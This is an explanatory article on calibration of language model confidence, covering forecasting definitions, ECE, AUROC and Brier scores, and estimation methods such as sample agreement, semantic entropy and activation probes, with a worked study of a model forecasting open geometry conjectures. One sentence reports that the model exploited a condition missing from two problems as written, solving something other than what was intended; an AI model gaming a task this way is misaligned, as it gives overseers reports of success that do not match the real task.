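# Calibrated Confidence in Language Model Reasoning

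## What does it mean for a model's confidence to be right?

A language model is a program that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. At each step the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because the draw is random, the same question can get different answers on different runs, and anyone with access to a model can ask it a question fifty times and count how often each answer appears. Most of the strongest systems in 2026 are reasoning models, which their developers have trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer. The text of those steps is called the reasoning trace.

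A model can also report how likely its answer is to be right, usually because the user asked. This stated confidence may be a figure, such as "85%", or a phrase, such as "fairly sure". The model generates it token by token, like the rest of the reply, and nothing in that process guarantees that it matches the actual chance that the answer is right. It is also hard to check, because a single answer is either right or wrong, and neither result shows whether 85% was the correct figure.

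### Matching numbers to frequencies

Weather forecasters ran into this problem decades before language models existed, and the standard definition comes from their trade. Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, a paper of 1982, calls a forecaster well calibrated if, of all the events to which he gives a probability of 30 percent, 30 percent happen in the long run, and the same holds for every other figure he uses. Plot the observed frequency against the forecast and a calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. For a language model, write p for the confidence and c for the outcome, with c = 1 for a right answer and c = 0 for a wrong one. Calibration then means

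P(c = 1 | p = v) = v, for every value v that the model states.

A model's confidence is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. If only 60% of them are right, the model is overconfident, and if 95% are right, it is underconfident.

The definition compares forecasts only with outcomes. It doesn't require knowing the "true" probability of rain on a particular Tuesday, or finding other days identical to that Tuesday, and Dawid doubted that two forecasters would even agree on which days those were. This suits language models well, because hardly any two questions are alike.

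Calibration is also a weak test, because a forecaster who quotes the long-run frequency of rain every day passes it. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) gives the example of a town where it rains every other day. One forecaster there always says 50%. Another has a crystal ball, says 0% or 100%, and is never wrong. Both are calibrated over all days, but the first is miscalibrated on the odd-numbered days alone, when it either always rains or never does. Dawid's strictest version requires forecasts to match frequencies on every subset of days that one could pick out using the information the forecaster had. The equivalent for a language model would be to check chemistry questions separately from history questions, since a model can be overconfident on the first and underconfident on the second, yet look calibrated on the exam as a whole.

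A forecaster's conviction that they are calibrated doesn't show that they are. Dawid (1982) proved that anyone who obeys the laws of probability, and who learns each outcome before making the next forecast, must be certain of being calibrated in the long run. He considered this an embarrassment for the theory, because practical forecasters often aren't calibrated and know it. Oakes (1985) showed that for any forecasting rule, one can describe an environment in which the rule fails, such as one where it rains at a different rate from the probability the rule announces. Calibration therefore depends on the environment as well as the forecaster, and one measures it by checking forecasts against outcomes.

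### A probability for something already settled

Giving an answer a 0.8 probability of being right can look like a category mistake when its correctness is already fixed. Whether it will rain tomorrow is still undecided today, but 91 is not a prime number (it is 7 times 13), and a proof is either valid or invalid before anyone reads it.

A model can assign a probability to an answer that is already fixed. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) argues that a predicted event need not lie in the future, as long as the predictor has no access to the outcome. Early calibration research used questions of this kind, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower and the freezing point of mercury. Dawid's essay on individual risk gives another example. Days after the raid that killed Osama bin Laden, Barack Obama said that it had been "a 55/45 situation". Whether bin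 Laden was in the house was already settled, so the 55 described the evidence available to Obama. Likewise, a model's 80% describes how likely an answer is to be correct given the model's limited information.

Höltgen defines forecasts as calibrated on a set of cases when Σp = Σc, meaning that the forecast probabilities add up to the number of events that occur. If a calibrated model answers 200 questions with 80% confidence each, about 160 of the answers are right, but we can't tell from the confidence alone which ones are wrong.

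A single figure therefore gets its meaning from a class of similar cases, and usually more than one class is possible. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The actress Angelina Jolie wrote in 2013 that her doctors put her risk of breast cancer at 87 percent, a figure that seems to come from statistics on women with a mutation in one of two genes. Grouping the same women by age or family history as well changes the figure. Dawid gives the example of Karl, a student about to sit a statistics exam. Karl's risk of failing could be estimated from his failure rate in all his other exams or from the failure rate of all the other statistics students. Both are reasonable, and they will usually differ.

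When a model is 80% confident about a point of tax law, the class of answers used to judge that confidence could be everything it answers at 80%, only those answers on tax, or only those on one country's tax law. The usual calibration test uses all the answers given at 80%, within the set of questions the experimenters chose. The result depends on the model, the wording of the prompt and the set of questions together, so there's no reason to expect it to hold if any of them changes.

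Perdomo and Recht, whom Höltgen quotes, hold that calibration helps people understand one another's numbers and doesn't mean much beyond that. Höltgen responds with the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Suppose that carrying one on a dry day causes 1 unit of annoyance, and getting caught in the rain without one causes 3. On a day with a chance p of rain, the average annoyance is 1 − p with the umbrella and 3p without it, so one should carry it whenever p is above 0.25. If the forecasts are calibrated, that threshold gives the lowest total annoyance, and people can work out their own thresholds from how much each outcome bothers them, without knowing anything about meteorology. If the forecaster's "30%" really means 10%, people following the same rule will carry umbrellas on too many dry days. Höltgen's view seems more convincing for anyone who has to act on a number. His argument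 is conditional, though, because counting errors is enough only when every case in the set matters equally. Ten errors in a hundred answers are tolerable in a quiz, but much less so if those ten answers are about drug doses.

### Before the attempt and after the answer

Two different questions go under the name of confidence. "Can I solve this?" comes before any work, and "is this right?" comes once there is an answer to look at. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, a paper from the research group Cohere Labs, write the difference as a difference in information. With x for the prompt, z for the reasoning trace and ŷ for the answer, they have

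confidence before the attempt = P(c = 1 | x)

confidence after the answer = P(c = 1 | x, z, ŷ).

If a model gets a problem right in six runs out of ten, the correct confidence before an attempt is 0.6. It is the same for all ten runs because nothing yet distinguishes them. After the answer, the ideal confidence is 1 on the six successful runs and 0 on the other four. A real model falls somewhere between these two cases. If its trace contains no usable sign of whether a particular run went well, 0.6 is still the best it can do.

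Finlay and colleagues trained models to state their confidence twice, once before the reasoning trace and once after the answer. On question sets unlike the mathematics used in training, the smaller model (7 billion parameters) reported confidence that was 4.97 percentage points higher the second time when its answer was right and 3.61 points lower when it was wrong. These changes are in the right direction but small.

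A forecast made before the attempt also needs to specify the conditions of the attempt. The chance of solving a problem in ten minutes without tools differs from the chance of solving it in a week with a computer algebra system, so "70%" alone is ambiguous. Confidence in a finished answer doesn't need these conditions, because it is the probability that the given answer is correct. In most experiments, an answer is correct if the final line matches an answer key, so a right answer reached by wrong reasoning counts as a success.

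### Four ways to keep score

Calibration measures how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right, while discrimination measures whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones, whatever the exact numbers. Suppose it rains on half of all days. A forecaster who says 100% before every wet day and 0% before every dry one has perfect calibration and discrimination. One who always says 50% is calibrated but has no discrimination. One who says 51% before every wet day and 50% before every dry one has perfect discrimination but poor calibration.

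Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures the first property. Sort N answers into bands of similar confidence. In each band b, take the mean confidence p̄(b) and the share of right answers c̄(b), find the gap between them, and average the gaps with each band weighted by the number n(b) of answers in it:

ECE = Σ (n(b)/N) × |p̄(b) − c̄(b)|.

Zero is the best value. The experimenter chooses where to cut the bands, and that choice can change the result, especially when some bands hold only a few answers.

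AUROC measures the second property. (The letters stand for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, a name left over from radar.) Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random; the AUROC is the chance that the right one has the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half:

AUROC = P(p_right > p_wrong) + ½ P(p_right = p_wrong).

Random confidence scores get an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and scores that rank every correct answer above every incorrect one get 1. AUROC depends only on this ranking, so halving every score or subtracting the same amount from all of them leaves it unchanged.

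The Brier score responds to both properties. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (p − c)².

An answer with 70% confidence adds 0.09 to the sum of squared errors if it is right and 0.49 if it is wrong. An answer with 50% confidence adds 0.25 either way, so an average of 0.25 is a useful baseline for a forecaster who never favors either outcome.

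The Brier score is a proper scoring rule. That term covers any score on which a forecaster does best, on average, by reporting the probability he actually holds. Suppose he believes the chance of being right is q and reports p. His expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

and since he can only influence the first term, he should set p = q. Squaring the difference is what does it. Had the rule been the plain difference |p − c|, a forecaster who believed 0.7 would expect a score of 0.42 for saying 0.7 and 0.30 for saying 1, so he would do better to exaggerate. Another proper rule in common use is the logarithmic score, the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what in fact happened. It costs 0.22 to say 80% and be right, 1.61 to say 80% and be wrong, and an infinite amount to say 100% and be wrong. ECE is not a proper scoring rule. A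 forecaster who knows the average success rate can bring it close to zero by repeating that rate, and throw away everything he knows about the single cases.

One can also take the Brier score apart. If all forecasts within a band are equal,

Brier = Σ (n(b)/N)(p̄(b) − c̄(b))² − Σ (n(b)/N)(c̄(b) − c̄)² + c̄(1 − c̄),

where c̄ is the share of right answers overall. The first term is the price of miscalibration. The second is a discount for bands whose success rates really do differ, which is where discrimination pays off, and the third depends only on how hard the questions were.

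### One hundred conjectures

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) shows how much these measures can differ. The study used ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, a reasoning model from OpenAI, on open problems in geometric analysis, which uses differential equations to study curved spaces. The researchers had the model list 100 unproved conjectures, 50 obscure and 50 moderately well known, each of which it estimated it had at least an even chance of proving or refuting. On August 12 it assigned each a probability of success, which is its confidence before the attempt. The same model family then worked on all 100 until September 1, with access to the literature, calculation software and parallel copies that checked one another's work. The claimed solutions also went through Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof line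 by line.

Thirteen of the 100 problems were unusable. Eight had been solved before the forecasts were made, two of them by the model itself while it was compiling the list. On two others, the model exploited a condition missing from the problem as written, so it did not solve the problem the mathematicians had meant to pose. Three more did not state a clear true-or-false question. The model solved 9 of the remaining 87, or 10.3%. Its mean forecast was 0.617, so if we add up the forecasts, as Höltgen's definition suggests, the model in effect predicted 53.67 solutions.

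| Forecast | Problems | Solved | Mean forecast | Share solved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 2 | 0.525 | 0.048 | 0.477 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 1 | 0.621 | 0.053 | 0.568 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 3 | 0.724 | 0.176 | 0.548 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 3 | 0.825 | 0.375 | 0.450 |
| 0.90–1.00 | 1 | 0 | 0.900 | 0.000 | 0.900 |

The ECE follows from the first and last columns of figures:

(42 × 0.477 + 19 × 0.568 + 17 × 0.548 + 8 × 0.450 + 1 × 0.900) / 87 = 0.513.

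On average, the forecasts were about 51 percentage points too high. The choice of bands doesn't affect this figure because the model was overconfident in every band. The gaps therefore all have the same sign, and their weighted average is the mean forecast minus the success rate, 0.617 − 0.103.

The Brier score was 0.351, which is worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% on every problem. A forecaster who said 9/87 on every problem would have scored much better, at (9/87) × (78/87) = 0.093, because that forecast is far off on nine problems but very close on the other 78.

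Even so, the AUROC was 0.714. Pairing each of the 9 solved problems with each of the 78 unsolved ones gives 702 pairs. In the forecasts that Khaitan and colleagues list, the solved problem had the higher forecast in 463 pairs and the same forecast in 77. Counting each tie as half gives (463 + 38.5)/702 = 0.714. The table shows the same pattern more coarsely, with the share of problems solved rising from 5% in the lowest band to 38% in the band from 0.80 to 0.89. The forecasts averaged 0.70 for solved problems and 0.61 for unsolved ones, which is the right order, though both averages are far above the 10% of problems that were solved.

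The two findings don't conflict, as a crude correction shows. Subtracting 0.5 from every forecast leaves the order of the problems unchanged, so the AUROC stays at 0.714, but it lowers the mean forecast to 0.117, close to the actual success rate.

| Forecast for each problem | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own figure | 0.513 | 0.351 | 0.714 |
| 0.5 for all | 0.397 | 0.250 | 0.5 |
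| 9/87 for all | 0 | 0.093 | 0.5 |
| The model's own figure minus 0.5 | 0.044 | 0.088 | 0.714 |

The last row relies on hindsight. Nobody knew on August 12 that 0.5 was the right amount to subtract, and nine successes are little evidence for choosing it even now. But the row does show that the main problem was confidence that was too high overall. In the breakdown of the Brier score, the difficulty of the problems contributed 0.093, miscalibration added 0.267, and differences between the bands subtracted 0.010. (These add up to 0.350; the missing 0.001 comes from differences within the bands.) The model's confidence carried a little information about which problems it could solve, but the error from miscalibration far outweighed that benefit.

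The constant forecast of 9/87 fails in the opposite way. Its ECE is zero, which is perfect by that measure, but it gives every problem the same probability and so can't help a mathematician decide which conjecture to try first. The model's own forecasts, though inflated, would have helped, because the model solved 4 of the 17 problems with a forecast of 0.75 or more (24%) and 5 of the other 70 (7%). Reporting ECE alone hides the uselessness of the constant forecast, while reporting AUROC alone would leave out the 45 missing solutions.

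A trained model can be well calibrated on average and still barely distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. In Finlay and colleagues' experiments, one comparison method had a 30-billion-parameter model state its confidence before it answered. On a test of numerical mathematics problems, its ECE was 0.023, almost the same as the 0.022 of their own method. But its AUROC was 0.508, close to chance, while their method's was 0.797. The comparison model got 82.8% of its answers right, and stating 82.8% confidence every time would have given a Brier score of 0.142. Its actual score was 0.143, so its stated confidence conveyed little beyond its average accuracy.

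### What the nine successes can bear

The study of conjectures shows overconfidence beyond serious doubt, though some of its other findings are less certain. Khaitan and colleagues give a 95% interval of 5.5% to 18.5% for the success rate, and even the upper end is far below the 61.7% confidence. Counting all 100 problems and every disputed solution raises the number of successes only to 13 and lowers the ECE only to 0.494.

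It is harder to say how large that gap would be on other problems, because the model chose these. It kept only conjectures to which it gave at least 0.50, so we don't know how well calibrated it is at 0.10 or 0.30, where most forecasts about open problems presumably belong. Choosing the problems that look most solvable also selects more than the usual share of those that only look solvable, so some overconfidence would appear even if the model's estimates were sound across the whole field. But this effect is unlikely to account for a 51-point gap.

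The evidence for the ranking is weaker. Several of the problems are related: one argument settled two conjectures about magnetic fields, and another settled three about singularities of surfaces, so the nine successes amount to fewer than nine independent pieces of evidence. Khaitan and colleagues allowed for this by resampling related problems in groups. On the 92 problems still open at the time of the forecasts, the resulting 95% interval for the AUROC ran from 0.407 to 0.906, which includes the 0.5 expected from random ranking. The only success among the better-known conjectures was one to which the model had given 0.50, the lowest forecast on the list.

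The outcomes are also uncertain. Lean's library doesn't yet contain much of the geometry involved, so several of the formal proofs assume geometric facts without proving them. Khaitan and colleagues also acknowledge that they haven't ruled out the possibility that some solution was already in the literature. If one or two successes were discounted, the overconfidence would be greater.

There was also no fixed budget, and the paper does not report how many attempts, how many parallel copies or how much computing went into each problem. If the more promising conjectures got more effort, the forecasts would have helped produce the successes that appear to confirm them. For that reason, Khaitan and colleagues decline in their appendix to claim that working through the problems in order of the model's confidence would have saved any computing.

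## Where can a confidence number come from?

Khaitan and colleagues obtained their forecasts in the simplest way, by asking the model for them. Other methods can give the same answer a very different number, and users can apply only those that work with the parts of the model they can see. Anyone who can send a prompt can ask for a stated confidence, or run the question several times and compare the answers. Some methods need the probability of each token, which not every provider returns. Others need the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes from the prompt to produce the next token. In practice, only the developer and people who run an open-weight model (one whose parameters the developer has published) on their own machines can read the activations.

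Suppose someone asks a reasoning model the same arithmetic problem ten times, and seven runs end in 12, two in 15 and one in 18. The methods differ widely in how much confidence they would give to 12.

### The probability of the answer tokens

The model has already computed a probability for every token it wrote, so reading off the probability of its answer costs nothing extra. If the answer s runs to several tokens, their probabilities multiply:

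P(s | x) = P(s₁ | x) × P(s₂ | x, s₁) × P(s₃ | x, s₁, s₂) × …

The product of the token probabilities shrinks as an answer gets longer. An answer of 20 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each gets 0.12 overall, even if every alternative was just another wording of the same answer. Many researchers therefore average the logarithms of the token probabilities instead. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* that this has had some practical success but has little theory behind it. Averaging doesn't solve the problem of wording, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" still split the probability of one answer.

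Multiple-choice questions avoid both difficulties. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) labelled each option with a letter, so that each answer was a single token. Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated in this format across a wide range of tests. But when they replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell, because the model picked that option too rarely.

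These are older results on models trained only to predict text. Kadavath and colleagues also tested versions trained further on human preferences, whose probabilities looked badly miscalibrated. Flattening all the probabilities by the same amount largely corrected this on three tests.

### What a finished trace hides

A reasoning model's answer comes at the end of a trace, and the probability of its tokens depends on everything in that trace. With z for the trace and a for an answer,

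P(a | x) = Σ P(z | x) × P(a | x, z),

where the sum runs over all the traces the model could write. The left side is the chance that a fresh run of the question ends in a. At the end of one run, the software can read only the last factor, P(a | x, z), for the single trace that the model happened to write.

These two numbers can be far apart. Suppose one of the ten runs makes a mistake halfway through and its trace ends with "so the total is 15". The final answer then only has to repeat the 15, so the model will probably give that token a probability close to 1, say 0.99. Runs whose traces end with 12 or 18 give 0.99 to those numbers in the same way. All ten runs show 0.99, although the model reaches 12 in only about 70% of them. The 0.99 is a good forecast of the next token but not of whether the answer is right, because the runs diverged at an earlier step, where the probabilities were less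 lopsided, and each trace had settled on its answer by the end.

Like Finlay and colleagues, *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) distinguishes uncertainty before an attempt from uncertainty about a finished answer. The probability of the answer tokens measures neither.

*Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that models often settle on an answer early and spend the remaining tokens justifying it, and that this pattern strongly predicts flawed reasoning. In *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, Gonzàlez I Català and Bibiane-Schönlieb (2026) tracked the probability of every candidate answer as the trace grew, in sixteen open-weight models. They found that traces with the same final answer and similar uncertainty along the way can still differ substantially in how they reached that answer. A single measure of uncertainty can't replace this tracking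 because it doesn't show which answers are likely. For example, a model that splits its probability equally between 12 and 15 is exactly as uncertain as one that splits it equally between 15 and 18.

Token probabilities along the trace carry information about correctness. *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics* (2026) divided each trace into ten equal parts and averaged the token confidence in each. Confidence rose markedly toward the end of correct traces, but rose less or fell in wrong ones. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) found that the shape of this curve strongly predicts whether the answer is right on mathematical and logical problems. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) used a stricter design, giving its classifier only the sequence of confidence values, without the question, the text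 or the answer.

Counting the tokens in a trace takes less computation than any of these methods. *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that trace length works as a confidence signal, even after adjusting for the difficulty of the problem. A more elaborate score might therefore work because it tracks length. *U-Space* (2026) reports that its own score still beat established methods with length held constant, across three reasoning models and four benchmarks.

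### Asking the model about its answer

Kadavath and colleagues introduced a method that adds one short step after the model answers. A second prompt shows the model the question and the proposed answer, and asks whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False. The confidence, which they call P(True), is the probability the model assigns to the token "A". The user needs access to token probabilities, but only one token has to be scored, however long the answer is.

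Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated, and its values were mostly near 50%. Adding twenty examples of judged answers improved calibration much more than it improved the ranking. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, though less for code and multi-step mathematics than for short factual answers.

The method's weakness is that the same model writes the answer and judges it. If an error was likely enough for the model to write, the model will often judge it likely enough to approve. Kadavath and colleagues observed something similar. Models of every size could more easily tell right answers from wrong ones when smaller models had written them.

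Stated confidence comes from asking the model the same question and reading its reply as text. This works with any model that can follow an instruction, uses only a few tokens, and lets the model draw on the whole trace. However, the result depends on the wording of the request as well as on the answer. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) compared six ways of getting the number from three open-weight reasoning models. In three of the methods, the model gave its confidence along with the answer. In the other three, a second pass read the finished trace and rated it. On mathematics, the AUROC of the second pass ranged from 0.676 to 0.738 depending on the instruction, even though the traces were identical. In every subject, the worst instruction was to look for hedging words.

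### Counting the answers

Sample agreement recovers what a single trace hides. Run the question K times, take the most common answer â, and count:

agreement = (number of runs that end in â) / K.

In the example, this gives 7/10 = 0.7 for the answer 12. The fraction estimates P(a | x), the chance that a fresh run ends in 12. The method needs access only to the answers, but it requires generating ten full traces instead of one.

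Ten runs also give only a rough estimate. The standard error is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 10) = 0.145,

or about 0.14, and a 95% interval for the underlying share runs from roughly 0.40 to 0.89. Halving the standard error takes forty runs. Even ten identical answers leave some room, because a model that gives a different answer in a quarter of its runs will still produce ten in a row about 6% of the time.

The main weakness of agreement is that a model can make the same mistake on every run, which more runs can't fix. Suppose the model misreads a problem the same way each time and all ten runs end in 15, when the right answer is 12. Agreement is then 1.0, and a hundred more runs would not lower it. Agreement measures consistency, which is evidence of correctness only to the extent that the model's wrong answers vary and its right answers match. Agreement can also be too low when a question has many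 right answers. A model asked ten times to name a European capital could give ten different correct answers and get an agreement of 0.1.

Agreement between sampled answers works best for detecting what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, which are wrong claims that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. In their example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D, even though the prompt was the same. They distinguish confabulations from errors that a model has learned from false statements in its training data, which it repeats on every run.

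### Grouping answers by meaning

Numbers are easy to match, but sentences aren't. If ten runs produce ten differently worded sentences, a program that compares them letter by letter finds no agreement at all, even when they all make the same claim. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed a remedy called semantic entropy, and Farquhar and colleagues developed it further. It has three steps:

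1. Sample several answers to the question. Farquhar and colleagues used ten.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each one implies the other, given the question. A second language model makes this judgment.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups, a measure of how widely the answers are spread.

With q(k) for the share of answers in group k,

semantic entropy = −Σ q(k) ln q(k).

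For groups of seven, two and one this comes to

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats,

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Ten answers with one meaning give 0, and ten with different meanings give ln 10, or 2.30. Had the program treated every wording as a separate answer, the example could have come out at 2.30 as well.

Unlike agreement, entropy also depends on how the minority answers are spread. A split of seven and three has an entropy of 0.61, and a split of seven, one, one and one has 0.94, but agreement is 0.7 in both. When the answers are plain numbers or letters, grouping them is trivial, and this sensitivity to spread is all that entropy adds. Entropy can rank answers, but it isn't a probability, so its calibration can't be measured until someone converts it to a scale from 0 to 1.

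The formula above, which counts all samples equally, is for users who see only text. Farquhar and colleagues' main version weights each answer by its token probability, and they found that the two perform similarly. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, using models from before 2025 such as LLaMA 2, semantic entropy reached an average AUROC of 0.790. P(True), with worked examples and the sampled answers in its prompt, reached 0.698, and entropy computed from token probabilities without grouping reached 0.691. The comparison shows that grouping by meaning helps with sentence-length answers, but it doesn't measure how much entropy improves on using the share of the largest group.

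The grouping step can go wrong. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, one model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The program put these in separate groups and flagged the answer as a likely confabulation, though the two replies don't contradict each other.

Long answers need more work, because two biographies of the same person may differ only in which facts they mention. Farquhar and colleagues split biographies written by GPT-4 into 150 individual claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. They sampled three new answers to each question and computed the entropy of those answers together with the original claim. The method ranked true claims above false ones better than P(True) did, but it multiplies the number of model calls.

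Like agreement, semantic entropy can't detect consistent mistakes. Ten identical wrong answers have an entropy of zero, the same as ten identical right ones. Farquhar and colleagues say their method doesn't guarantee that an answer is true.

### Reading the activations

A probe skips the model's words and works from its activations. To build one, a researcher collects questions with known answers, lets the model answer them, and records the activations h at some chosen point together with whether each answer was right. A simple probe then fits weights w and a constant b in

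confidence = σ(w · h + b),

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Once fitted, the probe adds almost nothing to the cost of a single run. The expense lies in the checked answers, and the risk is that new questions won't resemble them.

A forerunner of today's probes worked well on the kind of question it was trained on but poorly on a new task. Kadavath and colleagues added an extra output to their 52-billion-parameter model and trained it, along with the rest of the model, to predict from the question alone whether the model would answer correctly. For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers and used the share that were correct as the target. On trivia questions the model hadn't seen, the predictor had an AUROC of 0.864 and was very well calibrated. On a story-completion task, its AUROC fell to 0.606 and its Brier score rose to 0.431, much worse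 than the 0.25 it would get by always predicting 50%. After training on that task too, its AUROC there was 0.853 and its Brier score was 0.108.

The predictor trained only on trivia ranked arithmetic questions very well, with an AUROC of 0.928, but its calibration didn't carry over. Its Brier score on arithmetic was 0.194, compared with 0.042 when arithmetic was included in training.

Most probes take a snapshot of the activations at one point. Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, looked instead at how the activations build up. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its contribution to a running total. The successive totals form a path, which is what "trajectory" means in their title; it has nothing to do with the reasoning trace. They described the path with eleven geometric measurements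 at every layer. One of them, with m(k) for the contribution of layer k, is

coherence after layer l = ‖m(1) + … + m(l)‖ / (‖m(1)‖ + … + ‖m(l)‖),

the distance covered divided by the length of the path. Two contributions of length 3 and 4 at right angles give 5/7, or 0.71. If all contributions point the same way the value is 1, and if they cancel out it is 0. The probe combines these measurements with the probability of the answer token.

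Two answers can have the same final probability but reach it by different paths through the model's layers. In one pair of multiple-choice answers, one right and one wrong, the model gave both a probability of about 0.97. The contributions behind the wrong answer had already lined up with their final direction in the first third of the layers, while those behind the right one had not. This is only one pair, but in a wider test of nine models on five sets of 10,000 questions, the probe did better than answer-token probability in 41 of 45 combinations.

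Eusebi and colleagues measured this by ranking the answers from most to least confident and averaging the error rate over every possible cutoff, from keeping only the top answer to keeping them all. On a general-knowledge exam, using the probe instead of answer-token probability lowered this average from 50.5% to 28.7% for the smallest model, but only from 11.1% to 10.9% for a model with 14 billion parameters. The probe helped most where answer-token probability performed poorly.

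Eleven measurements per layer leave out some of the information in the activations. On a test about document summaries, a larger probe that used the full activations of an 8-billion-parameter model had an average error of 13.0%, compared with 21.1% for the geometric probe. Eusebi and colleagues also had to fit a separate probe for each model and task. In early trials on tasks left out of the fitting, the geometric probe beat answer-token probability only some of the time. The models all date from 2024 or earlier and answered with a single letter and no reasoning trace, so the result may not extend to reasoning models.

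### Two signals from two runs

Each source fails in its own way, so combining them should help. Del and colleagues measured how much. They ran each of their three reasoning models ten times per question on 17 tasks, and computed three scores from subsets of up to eight runs. The first was agreement, and the second was stated confidence, averaged over the runs that gave the most common answer. The third, the combined score, was the plain average of the other two, so an agreement of 0.7 and an average stated confidence of 0.9 would give 0.8.

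| AUROC | Stated confidence, 1 run | Stated confidence, 8 runs | Agreement, 8 runs | Combined, 2 runs | Combined, 8 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.794 | 0.842 | 0.884 |
| Other sciences | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.755 | 0.802 | 0.820 |
| Humanities | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.713 | 0.749 | 0.770 |

In all three fields, two runs with the combined score did better than eight runs with either signal alone. This saves a lot of compute with reasoning models, because each run generates another long trace.

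Part of the reason is probably that with two runs, agreement can only be 1 or 0.5, which leaves many pairs of answers tied. Suppose both runs agree on 70% of the questions that the model gets right and on 40% of those it gets wrong. Agreement then ranks 42% of right-wrong pairs correctly and leaves 46% tied, for an AUROC of 0.42 + 0.23 = 0.65. If stated confidence puts 70% of the tied pairs in the right order, the AUROC becomes 0.42 + 0.32 = 0.74, better than either signal alone. This would also explain why Del and colleagues got nearly the same result for almost any weighting of the two signals. They also found that the signals were least correlated, and combining them helped most, when there were few runs.

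The gain in mathematics, from 0.713 to 0.842, is about twice as large as in the other fields. Del and colleagues suggest this fits the heavy use of mathematics in training reasoning models, but most of the difference comes from one small task. Their average gives equal weight to three tasks, including a set of just 60 competition problems where stated confidence did unusually badly. On the other two tasks, with more than 1,300 questions each, the average gain is about 0.08, not much more than the 0.064 in the sciences and humanities. The advantage of two combined runs over eight runs of stated confidence also nearly disappears in mathematics, at 0.816 against 0.812.

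Stated confidence did worst in law, where its AUROC from one run was only 0.574. Agreement was the better signal there, but even the combined score with eight runs reached only 0.681. All these figures measure ranking. Del and colleagues deliberately left out calibration because stated confidence is often on the wrong scale and agreement can take only a few values.

### Several sources on one benchmark

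Results from different papers are hard to compare, since each uses its own models and questions. In January 2026, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues published a common test called RMCB in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* It contains 347,496 reasoning traces from six open-weight reasoning models with about 4 to 33 billion parameters, each marked by whether its answer was right. The training questions come from ten datasets and the test questions from six others, in medicine, finance, law, mathematics and general reasoning. An estimator might be trained on school-level word problems, for example, and tested on competition mathematics. RMCB therefore tests how well confidence estimates transfer to new questions, on which the trivia-trained predictor of Kadavath and colleagues lost its calibration.

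| What the estimator uses | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.603 | 0.279 |
| Token probabilities along the trace | 0.639 | 0.178 |
| Activations along the trace (best AUROC) | 0.659 | 0.154 |
| Text of the trace | 0.672 | 0.160 |
| Text of the trace, divided into steps | 0.670 | 0.148 |

The best AUROC, 0.672, came from a separate small language model that reads the finished trace as ordinary text and learns to predict whether the answer is right. This is still weak, because given one right and one wrong answer, the model scores the wrong one higher about a third of the time. The best ECE, 0.148, means that confidence and accuracy still differ by about 15 percentage points on average. More complex designs for processing the activations did not reliably beat simpler ones, and Khanmohammadi and colleagues suspect that the activations they recorded don't contain enough information.

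They also conclude that discrimination and calibration persistently trade off, because no method came first in both. The two leading methods are weak evidence for this. They are nearly the same, except that the second also accounts for how the trace divides into steps. That addition improved ECE by 0.012 and lowered AUROC by 0.002, while each method's AUROC varied by 0.03 or more across reasoning models.

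Stated confidence has by far the worst calibration of the estimators compared. Part of the gap in ECE may arise because the other estimators were trained on thousands of checked answers, while the models' stated figures were used without any correction. Stated confidence also has an AUROC of 0.603, well below what Del and colleagues found for single runs, though they used different models, prompts and questions.

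Other features of the design limit what we can conclude from the scores. Khanmohammadi and colleagues cut every response off at 4,096 tokens, whereas Del and colleagues allowed 60,000. Some answers may therefore count as wrong because the model ran out of space, and an estimator could score better by recognizing unfinished text. GPT-5-nano, another language model, graded answers to open-ended questions, so its mistakes affect both the training labels and the test results. RMCB also has no results for agreement or semantic entropy, because sampling several long traces per question took too much compute, so we can't tell from the table whether a second run would have helped more than a better classifier.

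| Source | Access needed | Cost | Characteristic failure |
|---|---|---|---|
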